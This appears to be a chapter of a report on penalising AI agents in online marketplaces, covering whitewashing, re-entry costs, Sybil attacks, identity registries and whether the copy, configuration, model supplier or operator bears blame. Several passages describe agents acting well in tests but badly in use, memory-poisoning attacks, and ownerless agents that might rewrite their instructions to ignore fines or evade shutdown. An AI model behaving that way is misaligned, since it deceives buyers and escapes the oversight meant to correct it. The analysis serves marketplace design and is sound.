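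In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a network in which some users never shared anything and took a new name after every transaction. When the other users always helped strangers, cooperation collapsed. Refusing all strangers worked if everyone could see everyone else's record, but failed if users knew only about their own dealings, because nobody would help first.

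The most robust policy was to judge strangers by how recent strangers had behaved. A user helped a stranger with a probability equal to the help recent strangers had given divided by the help they had taken. With shared records, this policy did as well as refusing all strangers until about a tenth of users were leaving each round.

The simulation tested only a few fixed strategies, so it does not show that this policy escapes Friedman and Resnick's proof. A patient attacker could behave well under several new names until trust recovered, and then exploit it. The policy spares honest newcomers in quiet periods but still penalises those who arrive during an attack. Turnover matters here, as it does in the earlier model. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) found that penalising all newcomers seriously harms a network's performance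 only when turnover is high.

Distrust of newcomers can reduce the average payoff by far more than 5 per cent if the marketplace penalises members for it. In one model in Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), whitewashers win if honest players help strangers at least half the time, although the exact limit depends on how many players start with a good record. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to the probability of helping a stranger, so a population that helps strangers 40 per cent of the time gets 40 per cent of the possible benefit. This is partly because the model gives a bad mark to anyone who refuses to help, even if the person refused is a stranger, so honest players get bad records for being careful. A marketplace should not mark its members down for declining to deal with newcomers.

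The same paper calculates how much a new name must cost to deter cheating. In its model, honest players cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move, while cheats always cheat. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, a cheat who changes names after every deal earns more than an honest player when a new name costs less than about 2.2. Between 2.2 and 4, a cheat still earns more by changing names than by keeping a bad one, but less than an honest player. Above 4, a cheat earns more by keeping the same name.

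The cheat changes names either every time or never, because the punishment for keeping a bad name is the same in every round. Rising penalties give it a reason to keep a name through the lighter early penalties and drop it before the heavier ones.

### How re-entry caps a ladder

Suppose an operator gains $12 each time its agent cheats, and the marketplace catches every violation. The first violation brings a warning, which costs nothing. The second costs $5, the third $20 and the fourth $100. The operator can abandon the identity at any time, and does so just before the last penalty is due.

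In general, let each violation earn g and let violation j cost s_j. An identity that the operator uses for k violations brings in

kg − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_{k−1}).

Repeated re-entry is profitable whenever a new identity costs less than the largest value this expression takes across all k. The table compares the lenient ladder with a flat penalty of $20 per violation.

| Violations before leaving | Total gain | Penalties paid, lenient ladder | Left over | Penalties paid, flat $20 | Left over |
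|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $0 | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| 2 | $24 | $0 | $24 | $20 | $4 |
| 3 | $36 | $5 | $31 | $40 | −$4 |
| 4 | $48 | $25 | $23 | $60 | −$12 |

Under the lenient ladder, the operator can cheat three times, pay $5 and leave before the $20 penalty. This is profitable unless a new identity costs at least $31. Under the flat penalty, the operator can cheat only once before leaving, so a new identity that costs $12 is enough to deter it.

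No penalty can bring the threshold below $12, because the operator returns under a new name instead of paying the last one. Raising the top penalty from $100 to $1 million would therefore not change the threshold. Each penalty that costs the operator less than the gain from cheating raises the threshold by the difference, which here is $12 for the warning and $7 for the $5 fine. A marketplace with lenient early penalties has to make re-entry more expensive or give up some of the leniency.

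When new identities are very cheap, the operator leaves even sooner. At $1 per identity, cheating twice before leaving earns $11.50 per violation after the cost of re-entry, while cheating three times earns only $10. The operator therefore leaves after the second violation and never pays a fine.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent* that an operator may have to win back its customers even where a new name is cheap. On blockchain registries, however, the operator may be able to replace much of its lost reputation with fake reviews. Xiong and colleagues, as cited by Zhang and colleagues, measured a median network fee for posting a feedback record of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain. At those rates, a hundred fake reviews would cost $5.50 on Ethereum or $0.42 on BNB Chain.

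### Missed violations, impatience and bonds

The $31 figure is calculated for a marketplace that catches every violation. If the marketplace catches only half, the operator commits two violations on average for each one caught, and gains $24 per rung instead of $12. The threshold for the lenient ladder rises to $71, and the operator leaves just before the $100 penalty. The flat $20 penalty no longer works, because an operator that gains $24 for every $20 it pays has no reason to change its name.

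The calculation also gives later gains and penalties the same weight as earlier ones. If the operator discounts each successive violation by 10 per cent and pays for a new identity in advance, the threshold falls to about $28. But if the re-entry cost is mainly lost future sales, impatience reduces that cost too. An operator that plans to quit is not deterred by the cost of returning. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44 per cent before they left.

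A bond makes the largest difference, because the marketplace already holds the money when the operator abandons an identity. Suppose each identity needs a $20 bond, which the operator must top up after every deduction. With the flat penalty, the operator now loses $8 each time it cheats, even if new names are free. The bond doesn't increase the penalties, so with the lenient ladder, re-entry is still profitable if it costs less than $19. The operator gains $24 by cheating twice, and the marketplace can deduct only the $5 due for the second violation.

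The gains from misbehaving may also grow as clients come to trust an agent. An agent could behave well until a client gives it $500 to hold, and a re-entry cost of $31 would not deter it from taking the money.

### What honest newcomers pay

A marketplace that cannot tell a returning cheat from a first-time seller has to charge both of them the same to enter. Suppose it sets an entry fee just high enough to make repeated re-entry unprofitable in the original example, which is $31 with the lenient ladder or $12 with the flat penalty. An honest seller whose software sometimes fails, and who gains nothing from the failures, would pay these totals:

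| Accidental violations | Lenient ladder with $31 entry fee | Flat $20 penalty with $12 entry fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31 | $12 |
| 1 | $31 | $32 |
| 2 | $36 | $52 |
| 3 | $56 | $72 |

The lenient ladder is better for a seller that has two or three accidents, and slightly better for one that has a single accident. A seller that has none pays $19 more to join for leniency it never uses, so some careful newcomers will decide not to join.

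For a small seller, $31 is a lot of money, equal to the revenue from roughly 120 sales at the average x402 payment of about 26 cents. But a seller of 26-cent services can't gain $12 by cheating on one sale, so the fee should depend on how much a seller in that role could take. If the marketplace gave new sellers only orders on which cheating would gain them $2, the threshold under the lenient ladder would fall from $31 to $4. Honest newcomers would then miss out on larger orders until they had built a record, which is the waste that Friedman and Resnick warn about.

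A marketplace could instead start newcomers at a harsher sanction. In a model from *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), giving newcomers a better starting reputation makes the community better off but strengthens the incentive to return under a new name. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) recommends the highest starting reputation at which the benefit of a fresh start is still smaller than its cost. In the $12 example, removing the free warning for newcomers lowers the threshold from $31 to $19, and starting them at the $20 penalty lowers it to $12. Established sellers could earn milder sanctions through a clean record, much as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. This seems a better default than a high fee for everyone, since a newcomer pays more only if something goes wrong.

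Marketplaces also have a statistical reason to be stricter with newcomers. In the earlier example of 1,000 translation agents, the first round of audits flagged 20 dishonest ones. If all 20 return under new names in a month when 80 honest sellers join, a fifth of the newcomers are dishonest. At that share, as calculated earlier, a single flag is enough to justify exclusion. An honest seller whose file reader breaks in its first week therefore looks like a probable cheat, because so many of the sellers who joined with it are dishonest.

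Checks at entry can also put off people who could easily afford a fee. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor. The group began asking for information so that a coordinator could verify that people were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Commenting declined, but there was no convincing evidence that malicious posts had fallen substantially, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

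## Who should bear the penalty: the running copy, the model or the operator?

Suppose the translation company runs twenty copies of its agent under one name, and one of them invents ten pages of a lease. The marketplace could shut out that copy, the setup all twenty share, the language model they run on, or the company itself.

### Four possible targets

Banning the copy that misbehaved removes a twentieth of the company's capacity. The other nineteen copies have the same instructions and the same faulty file reader, and the company can start a replacement in seconds. If an instance lasts only as long as one chat, as in the definition by Chan and colleagues, the copy may no longer exist when the buyer complains. A ban at this level makes sense only when the fault is confined to one copy, for example because an attacker has planted false information in its memory. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu,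 Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an attack that did this 98.2 per cent of the time using only ordinary queries. Restarting that copy from clean files would fix the problem, as long as the copies don't share a memory.

A ban on the configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory together, would stop all twenty copies. Instructions alone can greatly change how an agent behaves. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents that all ran on the same Grok model but had different profiles. In one of its studies, a single agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations". Banning that profile would have stopped the main offender without removing the other nine agents, as a ban on the model would have done.

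If a marketplace bans a configuration and recognises it by an exact fingerprint of its files, the operator can evade the ban by changing one word in the agent's instructions. If the ban covers all similar configurations, an operator that has repaired its agent stays banned. When an altered agent becomes a new one is an open question, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026). A marketplace can avoid this question by banning any agent the operator runs in that role until the operator shows that the fault is gone.

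Excluding the underlying model would punish every seller that uses it, including careful ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so banning one family could shut out much of the market. The ban would also be hard to enforce because A2A, a Google protocol for communication between agents, is designed to hide what an agent runs on behind its description of itself.

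The companies that supply models may be more useful as enforcers. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that large models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies, which could check a list of sanctioned agents before serving a customer. An operator could still avoid this check by running an open model on its own machines.

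Only the operator can both weigh the loss of a bond against the income from padded translations and change any part of the agent. A penalty on the operator also covers every copy and every later version of the agent. Operators can escape a penalty by setting up another company, paying someone to act as a front, or having no money to lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a sanctioned operator's new agents might start on probation, so that the record follows the operator when the software changes. They also warn that owners may deny responsibility by saying they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. A marketplace can rule out that defence in its terms of entry.

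A penalty on the whole operator can be too broad. If the translation company also runs an image-captioning agent that works well, the translation agent's broken file reader is no reason to suspend the captioning agent. Deliberate padding may be a reason, because it is evidence about the people who run both agents.

### The case against sanctioning agents

Hu and colleagues argue that penalties after the fact are the wrong tool for language-model agents. They start from reputation, which informs future customers and also punishes, since a seller with a bad record loses work. For this to keep people honest, they say, eight conditions must hold, and agents fail all of them:

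| Condition | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The rated party persists | The name stays while the model or instructions behind it change |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Updates, new instructions and even long conversations alter how an agent acts |
| The same parties meet again | A different configuration may answer next time |
| Both sides remember | The operator can wipe or edit the agent's memory |
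| Others can observe the behaviour | An agent can behave well in a test and badly in use |
| A bad reputation hurts | The model does not change during use, so a penalty leaves no lasting trace in it |
| A new identity is costly | Copies and new names cost almost nothing |
| Others learn from the penalty | Each agent works from its own text and does not see what happened to the rest |

Hu and colleagues trace these failures to four features of agents. The operator can replace an agent's parts one by one, its character depends on its instructions, its memory sits outside the model, and anyone who has the files can copy it. The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case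 because an agent doesn't even have a single body.

The translation company could therefore earn a thousand good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one that invents pages. This is almost the reverse of whitewashing, because the company keeps its name and its ratings, and buyers trust it with larger orders than they should. Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering". They also worry that a rating shifts blame from the operator, whom a regulator could reach, to a score for which nobody is responsible.

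They then go through the four purposes of punishment set out by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Deterrence fails because an agent carries no fear of punishment from one session to the next. Retribution needs someone who can suffer. Incapacitation fails because an identical copy can start within seconds of a ban. Rehabilitation fails because the agent does not grow morally through experience, and retraining is something its operators do to it. If the operator wrote "you have been punished for inventing pages" into the agent's instructions, the agent might produce a fine apology, but it would lose the lesson once that text was removed.

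Hu and colleagues prefer to limit in advance what agents can do. They propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory resets its reputation and triggers a new evaluation. While the agent worked, software would compare its actions with its declared behaviour and restrict or stop it if they differed. They admit that they have not settled how small a change should count. If every small change counted, an honest seller that corrected a typo in its instructions would lose years of ratings. They also admit that operators may learn to imitate approved behaviour.

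### Penalties on operators

Hu and colleagues accept that, for today's services with identifiable operators, a marketplace can punish them, since the agent need not fear a penalty if the company behind it does. They think this approach fails in long chains of delegation, where the person at the top takes the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. It fails completely when an agent has no operator, for instance because another agent created it or its owner abandoned it. They believe the web is moving towards both situations.

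In a marketplace, however, the operator is more often unknown than missing. A court needs to find the operator before it can collect a fine, but a marketplace that already holds a bond can keep it without knowing whose money it is. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make it unprofitable to create many identities, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and leaves an agent's character and memory as changeable as before. The concession matters a lot for a sanction ladder because most of its rungs are deposits and restrictions, which don't depend on changing the agent's character.

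Hu and colleagues' answer about corporations also suggests penalizing the operator. Companies, like AI agents, have no bodies, yet they care about their reputations. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the people behind a company, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. A translation company that forfeits a bond also has people behind it, who can replace the file reader. The buyer needs the agent to stop inventing pages, whether or not it has improved morally.

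Their answers to several other objections are more convincing. Better training may give agents steadier characters, but an operator can still swap an agent's parts or copy the whole agent. A model that kept learning after release might remember a penalty, but its behaviour would also keep shifting, which would make its record less informative. Customer reviews work for ordinary goods partly because a manufacturer is liable for defects and the goods stay much the same. Human character changes too, but nobody can copy a person or restore one to an earlier state. They say their comparison with dissociative identity disorder does not trivialise the suffering of people who have it, because they are comparing the problem of governance, not the experience.

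Hu and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when participants can freely change their names. In Friedman and Resnick's model, cooperation survives with a modest loss of efficiency, as long as newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

### Bans as containment

A ban can also protect buyers without changing anyone's incentives. Leibo and colleagues list removing a faulty AI system as one purpose of sanctions, alongside deterrence, retribution and reform. Hu and colleagues would reply that the same configuration will be back in seconds. That defeats a ban on one copy, but a ban on a name still makes the operator spend time winning customers again.

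Suppose the translation agent handles 100 orders a day and pads 10 per cent of them. After a ban, the operator relaunches it unchanged under a new name, and its volume recovers steadily over ten days. It misses about 500 orders, so the ban prevents about 50 padded translations. If fake reviews let it recover in a single day, the ban prevents only about five. Unless the ban applies to the operator, containment therefore depends, as deterrence does, on how hard it is to return under a new name.

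Results from the simulated town partly support Hu and colleagues. In a study in which agents could report crimes from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending, with a median of one game hour between a sanction and its next crime. When the researchers programmed the town's software to block every criminal action before it took effect, there were no crimes. But the town had no operator who lost money through the sanctions and could rewrite the offender's profile in response. The study therefore tested whether sanctions reform an agent, but not whether they would prompt a company to change the agent it runs.

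Advance refusal also cannot reliably stop false content, which is a serious limit in a marketplace. Software can recognise a command to punch somebody because the command has a fixed form, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that their rules cannot judge whether a message is misleading. An invented page of a lease has the same form as a genuine one. A marketplace can block double selling or an oversized payment in advance, but it still needs checks and penalties afterwards for false content.

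By default, the marketplace should record offences under the operator's name and restrict the configuration that caused the harm. It can impose the restriction before anyone knows whether the operator was dishonest. Changing the model or instructions should not erase the operator's record, although it may justify testing the agent again.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity to mean tying an agent's actions to a responsible human. The paper argues that the law will also need "thick" identity, dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Thin identity doesn't require settling how many agents there are. For example, if twenty translation agents all trace back to one company, the marketplace knows whom to charge.

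Arbel and colleagues explain the need for thick identity with a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law should treat the twins separately. If both are satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her money so that nobody can seize it. In that case, the law should punish both. Copies of an agent may resemble the twins in either case. If the copies all share one goal, the loss of a single copy hardly matters to the rest.

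They argue that holding humans liable is not enough, because even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. They give the example of an employee who goes on a murderous rampage at Wal-Mart. The company should pay if a manager encouraged the killing or could easily have prevented it, but nobody would want a legal system that could punish only the company. They add that making the owner pay deters nothing, and may be unfair, if the owner had no practical way to prevent the harm.

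They propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. For the translation business it would work like this:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are.
2. A managing AI system receives a secret digital key, with which it can sign contracts and spend the A-corp's money.
3. The manager gives other systems narrower permissions. One copy may read leases, and another may spend up to $100 on dictionaries.
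4. Any action signed with the key or one of these permissions counts as the A-corp's own. It cannot plead that a copy exceeded its authority.
5. If a customer wins damages, the A-corp pays from its assets.

The owners normally risk only what they invested. Courts could make them pay more if they left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it for fraud.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow without anyone defining it. An AI system needs money for computing power whatever its goal, so a manager has reason to share control only with systems it expects to pursue the same goal. They predict that an A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its money and close. They base all this on economic reasoning and an analogy with ordinary companies, and the public registry that the scheme needs does not yet exist. Hu and colleagues consider the proposal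 a useful complement to their own argument, but point out that it rearranges liability without making the agent itself answerable to its reputation.

For a marketplace, the A-corp's money matters more than its philosophy. If the chance of being caught is p, the fine is F and the A-corp has assets A, the expected penalty is

p × min(F, A).

An A-corp that can gain $12 by cheating and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught needs at least $24 in assets for a fine to deter it. If it can steal $500 of a client's money, it needs $1,000. Raising the fine above its assets adds no deterrence. The owners can also take profits out before a penalty arrives, or set up a second A-corp. Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create vast numbers of them, since each one costs money to register and fund. A marketplace would be safer if it counted offences by owner, which the public record of ownership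 would allow.

### Agents without an operator

Some agents may have no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay for damage when the owner is abroad or unknown. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies.

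Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), asks whether money could discipline such an agent. It would have to keep a persistent identity, so that the agent that loses the money is still the one that broke the rule. It would have to value money, which is plausible because even an agent that only wants to read Proust needs to buy computing power. And a legal system would have to be able to threaten its assets, which in turn has four requirements:

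- The law can trace actions to the agent.
- The law can reach its money, including money held in cryptocurrency.
- The agent has enough money for the loss to matter.
- Courts can apply the rules consistently to a vast number of very fast actions.

Pearson describes an "incidence problem", in which whatever makes the decision may not be what bears the penalty. An agent could trade through several legal entities and sacrifice one of them, or pay a human to open an account. Pearson doubts the comparison with ordinary companies that Arbel and colleagues use to argue that A-corps would not multiply. A large firm avoids splitting itself into thousands of subsidiaries because that would disrupt its work, but a lone agent may have no internal operations to disrupt.

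An agent might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer influence it, or treat a fine as the price of breaking the rule. Insurance could provide money the agent lacks, but premiums reflect risk only if the agent cannot discard its claims history. Pearson concludes that financial incentives could make a mostly well-behaved agent more careful but probably would not stop a malicious one. Threatening to shut an agent down may be worse than fining it, because an agent with nothing left to lose has no reason to cooperate. The agents best at evading shutdown would also be the ones that survive to make copies.

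Ownerless agents are easier for marketplaces to handle than for courts. A court has to deal with such an agent after it has caused harm, but a marketplace can refuse to let it hold clients' money until it has deposited an equal amount. The deposit would compensate buyers even if the agent did not care about losing it. Requiring a deposit is therefore probably a better admission test than trying to find out what the agent wants.

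### When the model supplier is at fault

An operator may be penalised for a fault it did not create. The translation agent's false pages come from both its file reader and its language model. Suppose the reader drops pages from 5 per cent of scanned leases, and the model invents text to fill the gap 80 per cent of the time. Buyers then receive false pages in 4 per cent of scanned leases. Halving either rate would halve the harm. The operator chose the reader, but another company trained the model.

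*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against placing the whole burden on one party, because that party would be liable for things it does not know about or control. A model's developer knows its weaknesses best, while its users know best what they need it to do. On prevention, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a supplier cannot foresee every problem that arises when customers connect its model to new tools, but can fix some faults more reliably than hundreds of customers working separately.

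Suppose 500 sellers use the model, and each could spend $200 on a check that counts the pages the reader has extracted and stops the order if any are missing. If the marketplace fines each careless seller $300, every seller buys the check and together they spend $100,000. The supplier could train the model to report missing pages for $30,000, but no seller would pay for that alone. Publishing failure rates for each model could give the supplier a commercial reason to act, and the marketplace would not have to prove anything against it.

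Failure rates would also help locate the fault. Suppose auditors normally flag 2 per cent of orders. If one seller's rate is 8 per cent while others using the same model stay at 2, that seller's tools or instructions are the likely cause. If the rate rises to 8 per cent for all the sellers using that model in the week it is updated, the model is the likelier cause. The marketplace would need to know which model each seller used, and sellers would have a reason to blame a popular one.

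The law only partly settles how to divide the blame. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) to the makers of defective components and software. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model supplier, the toolmakers, the operator and the human reviewer.

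*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests judging developers by how they designed a system and what risks they knew about, and users by how they acted given what the system was known to do. In the translation agent's case, the supplier would bear more of the blame if its own tests had revealed the invented text and it had told nobody. The operator would bear more of the blame if it had ignored a published warning about unreadable scans.

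A buyer with a false lease should not have to wait for that argument to be settled. The marketplace usually has an agreement with the operator and none with the model supplier, so it makes sense for the operator to refund the buyer and stop selling translations of scanned documents, whoever caused the fault. The operator can then try to recover the money from the supplier, if its contract allows. Whether the incident also counts as an offence is a separate decision. An operator that could not reasonably have known about the fault should be quarantined but get no mark on its record. If it learns of the fault and keeps selling, the next false lease should count as the operator's offence.

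## How can identities be made hard to discard or multiply?

To stop whitewashing and Sybil attacks, a marketplace has to know which identities belong to the same party.

### What software can prove about itself

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that computers that know nothing about one another can almost never establish among themselves that each identity belongs to a different party. Unless a central authority vouches for them, two identities can directly prove they are separate only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

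Suppose a marketplace asks each new agent to solve a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for ten minutes. Douceur proves four general results, which here give a dishonest operator four ways round the test:

- With 50 times the computing power of the smallest honest seller, the operator can pass as 50 sellers.
- If agents can take the test at different times, one ordinary computer can pass it 144 times a day.
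- If the marketplace also admits anyone for whom three members vouch, an operator with three identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 90 honest members do the testing in groups of three, each at a different time, one ordinary computer can show a different identity to each group and end up with 30.

The test would work only if everyone had nearly the same resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same moment, and a newcomer needed more parties to vouch for it than there were dishonest parties. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators can rent as much computing power as they can afford.

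A computer that has solved a puzzle for one identity can then solve one for the next. Data storage partly avoids this problem, because a tester can keep checking that each identity still holds the data it received. A money deposit has the same advantage, because a dollar locked up for one identity cannot also be locked up for another.

The alternative is a central authority, though it may not look like one. For example, systems that identify computers by internet address, or by a key built into a chip, rely on whoever hands out the addresses or makes the chips. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive.

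### Why fake ratings are hard to filter out

A marketplace could accept that some identities are fake and look for a rating formula that limits their influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula can fully resist fake identities. A formula is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which agents they belong to. PageRank, Google's well-known method for ranking web pages, is symmetric.

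Suppose five honest agents rate one another, and the best translator gets top marks from the other four. A dishonest operator registers five new names and has them rate one another in exactly the same way. A symmetric formula must give the fake best translator the same score as the real one. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the stronger result that, under any symmetric formula, an agent can in some cases improve its rank by adding just one identity.

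The solution is to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the buyer or a few agents that the marketplace has already checked. A method called maximum flow treats each trust relationship as a pipe of limited width and calculates how much trust can flow from the starting point to a given seller. A seller cannot raise its own score by adding fake identities, because any trust that reaches them has to come through the same pipes. But it may still overtake a rival whose trust flows through it by cutting off that flow. The PathRank algorithm prevents both kinds of manipulation by ranking sellers by their shortest chain of trust from the starting point. An agent lies only on the shortest chains to agents that already rank below it, so cutting them off doesn't improve its rank.

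Giving newcomers less weight than established agents also breaks the symmetry, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose 40 established agents, with one vote each, report that the translation agent invents pages. Its operator creates 1,000 new identities to praise it, each with a weight of 0.05:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50, against 40 × 1 = 40.

The fake identities win, and 801 would have been enough. At the posting fees Xiong and colleagues measured, 1,000 ratings would cost about $55 on Ethereum but $2.70 on Base. Cutting the weight to 0.01 would raise the number needed to only 4,001, which would cost about $11 on Base.

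A limit on the combined weight of all newcomers works better. If newcomers together can never count for more than 10 votes, the 40 established agents win however many names the operator creates. But honest newcomers share the same 10 votes. If 20 of them join alongside the 1,000 fakes, the combined influence of those 20 falls from 1 vote to about 0.2. The operator could also create the identities early and wait until they count as established. An identity should therefore gain weight by doing something hard to fake, not just by getting older.

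### Tying an agent to someone or something else

Proposals for agent identity differ mainly in what they tie an identity to.

| Tied to | Cost to an honest operator | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A verified legal owner | Identity checks and registration | Set up another company or pay a front |
| One living person | Proof of not having applied before | Rent or steal a credential |
| Authority delegated by a person or company | Issuing and renewing permissions | Delegate to many agents |
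| A blockchain wallet | A small network fee | Open another wallet |
| A token that nobody can transfer | No sale of the agent together with its record | Lend out the key that controls it |
| Trust from earlier customers | An entry fee and small orders at first | Behave well, then cheat |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes the strictest version. Before entering the market, every agent would need an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would also apply to agents created by other agents, so the translation company could not escape its record by having its agent launch a successor. After a breach of trust, the marketplace could quickly revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its whole transaction history for investigation.

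They have in mind a controlled market separated from the open internet, where an identity check for everyone is easier to justify. An open marketplace that adopted the rule would become much less open. It would also have to track the people behind each company, since an owner can set up a second A-corp. According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), Argentina's Congress is considering a bill to create a legal form like the A-corp, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July.

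Hadfield and her co-authors describe a less intrusive scheme, which participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. An operator registers its agent with an independent registry and gets a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to a responsible person or company. The registry can also hold a profile of the agent, including what its owner has authorised it to do and which models it uses.

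The list of models could help reveal when an operator swaps the software behind a trusted name. Reputation methods built for stable identities do not directly address such swaps, according to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026). Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to track which agents are copies or offshoots of others, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

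Delegation credentials only let a seller check that an agent has permission to buy. The law firm might issue one that allows its agent to spend up to $20 per translation until Friday, and cancel it if something goes wrong. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that every link from organisation to employee to agent should be limited, open to audit and revocable. But the law firm could issue a thousand such credentials, so they do little against Sybil attacks unless the marketplace can see that they all come from the same firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making this shared origin visible to other agents, with statistical detection of fake accounts as a fallback.

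A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. If each person can get only one credential, it resembles the irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick proposed. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Anduin* that such a credential certifies identity, not the quality of a service, and that standards made for humans fit software agents poorly. The first objection matters less for sanctions than for choosing a seller, because recognising a banned person is much of what a marketplace needs to enforce sanctions. The marketplace would have to count offences by person rather than by agent, since one person may run many agents.

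### What the ERC-8004 registries record

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard behind many agent listings, ties an identity only to a wallet. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores scores from clients, who can withdraw a score but not delete it.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by running the task again or by a cryptographic proof.

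Xiong and colleagues studied three blockchains up to May 2026 and found no working validation registry on any of them, so buyers could rely only on the scores.

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a dishonest operator can buy one with a good record. An operator with a bad record can start again with a new wallet. Agents may list their identities on other blockchains, but nobody verifies the list, so a seller can leave out one that has drawn complaints. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half of the total, and the top 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of all agents. Some of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents for their users, so a wallet with hundreds of identities is not necessarily part of a Sybil attack.

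The reputation registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. On each of the three blockchains, a single top score could lift the median rated agent above 90, the threshold Xiong and colleagues chose for a trustworthy seller. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 98 per cent of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reviewers they had flagged as coordinated, 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 78 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 87 per cent on Base had no feedback left. A marketplace that used these scores to decide whom to penalise could be relying largely on coordinated reviews.

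*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the credentials non-transferable to prevent "identity shedding", in which an agent keeps its money and abilities but drops its liabilities and sanctions. A non-transferable token stops the open sale of a good name, but its owner can still hand over the secret key or run somebody else's agent under the name for a fee. The owner can also apply for a second token unless the issuer checks who is asking.

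### How AgentValve limits the damage

AgentValve, the payment system that Zhang and colleagues designed, limits the total amount of money honest buyers can have at risk with fake identities, without trying to find out which identities are fake. It adapts a method from Bazaar, a system that Post, Shah and Mislove developed for human online marketplaces.

Suppose the law firm's agent trusts a proofreading agent with up to $10, and the proofreading agent trusts the translation agent with up to $8. A six-dollar order would go like this:

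1. Finding a route. Software outside the blockchain looks for chains of trust from the buyer to the seller. Here there is one chain, which can support a payment of up to $8.
2. Reserving trust. A program on the blockchain checks the chain, sends the $6 to the translation agent, and reserves $6 of trust on both links. That leaves $4 on the first link and $2 on the second for other payments.
3. Feedback. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the translation agent worth $6. Neutral feedback only frees the reserved trust. Negative feedback destroys it, so the links stay at $4 and $2.
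4. Deadline. If the buyer gives no feedback in time, anyone can have the payment treated as neutral.

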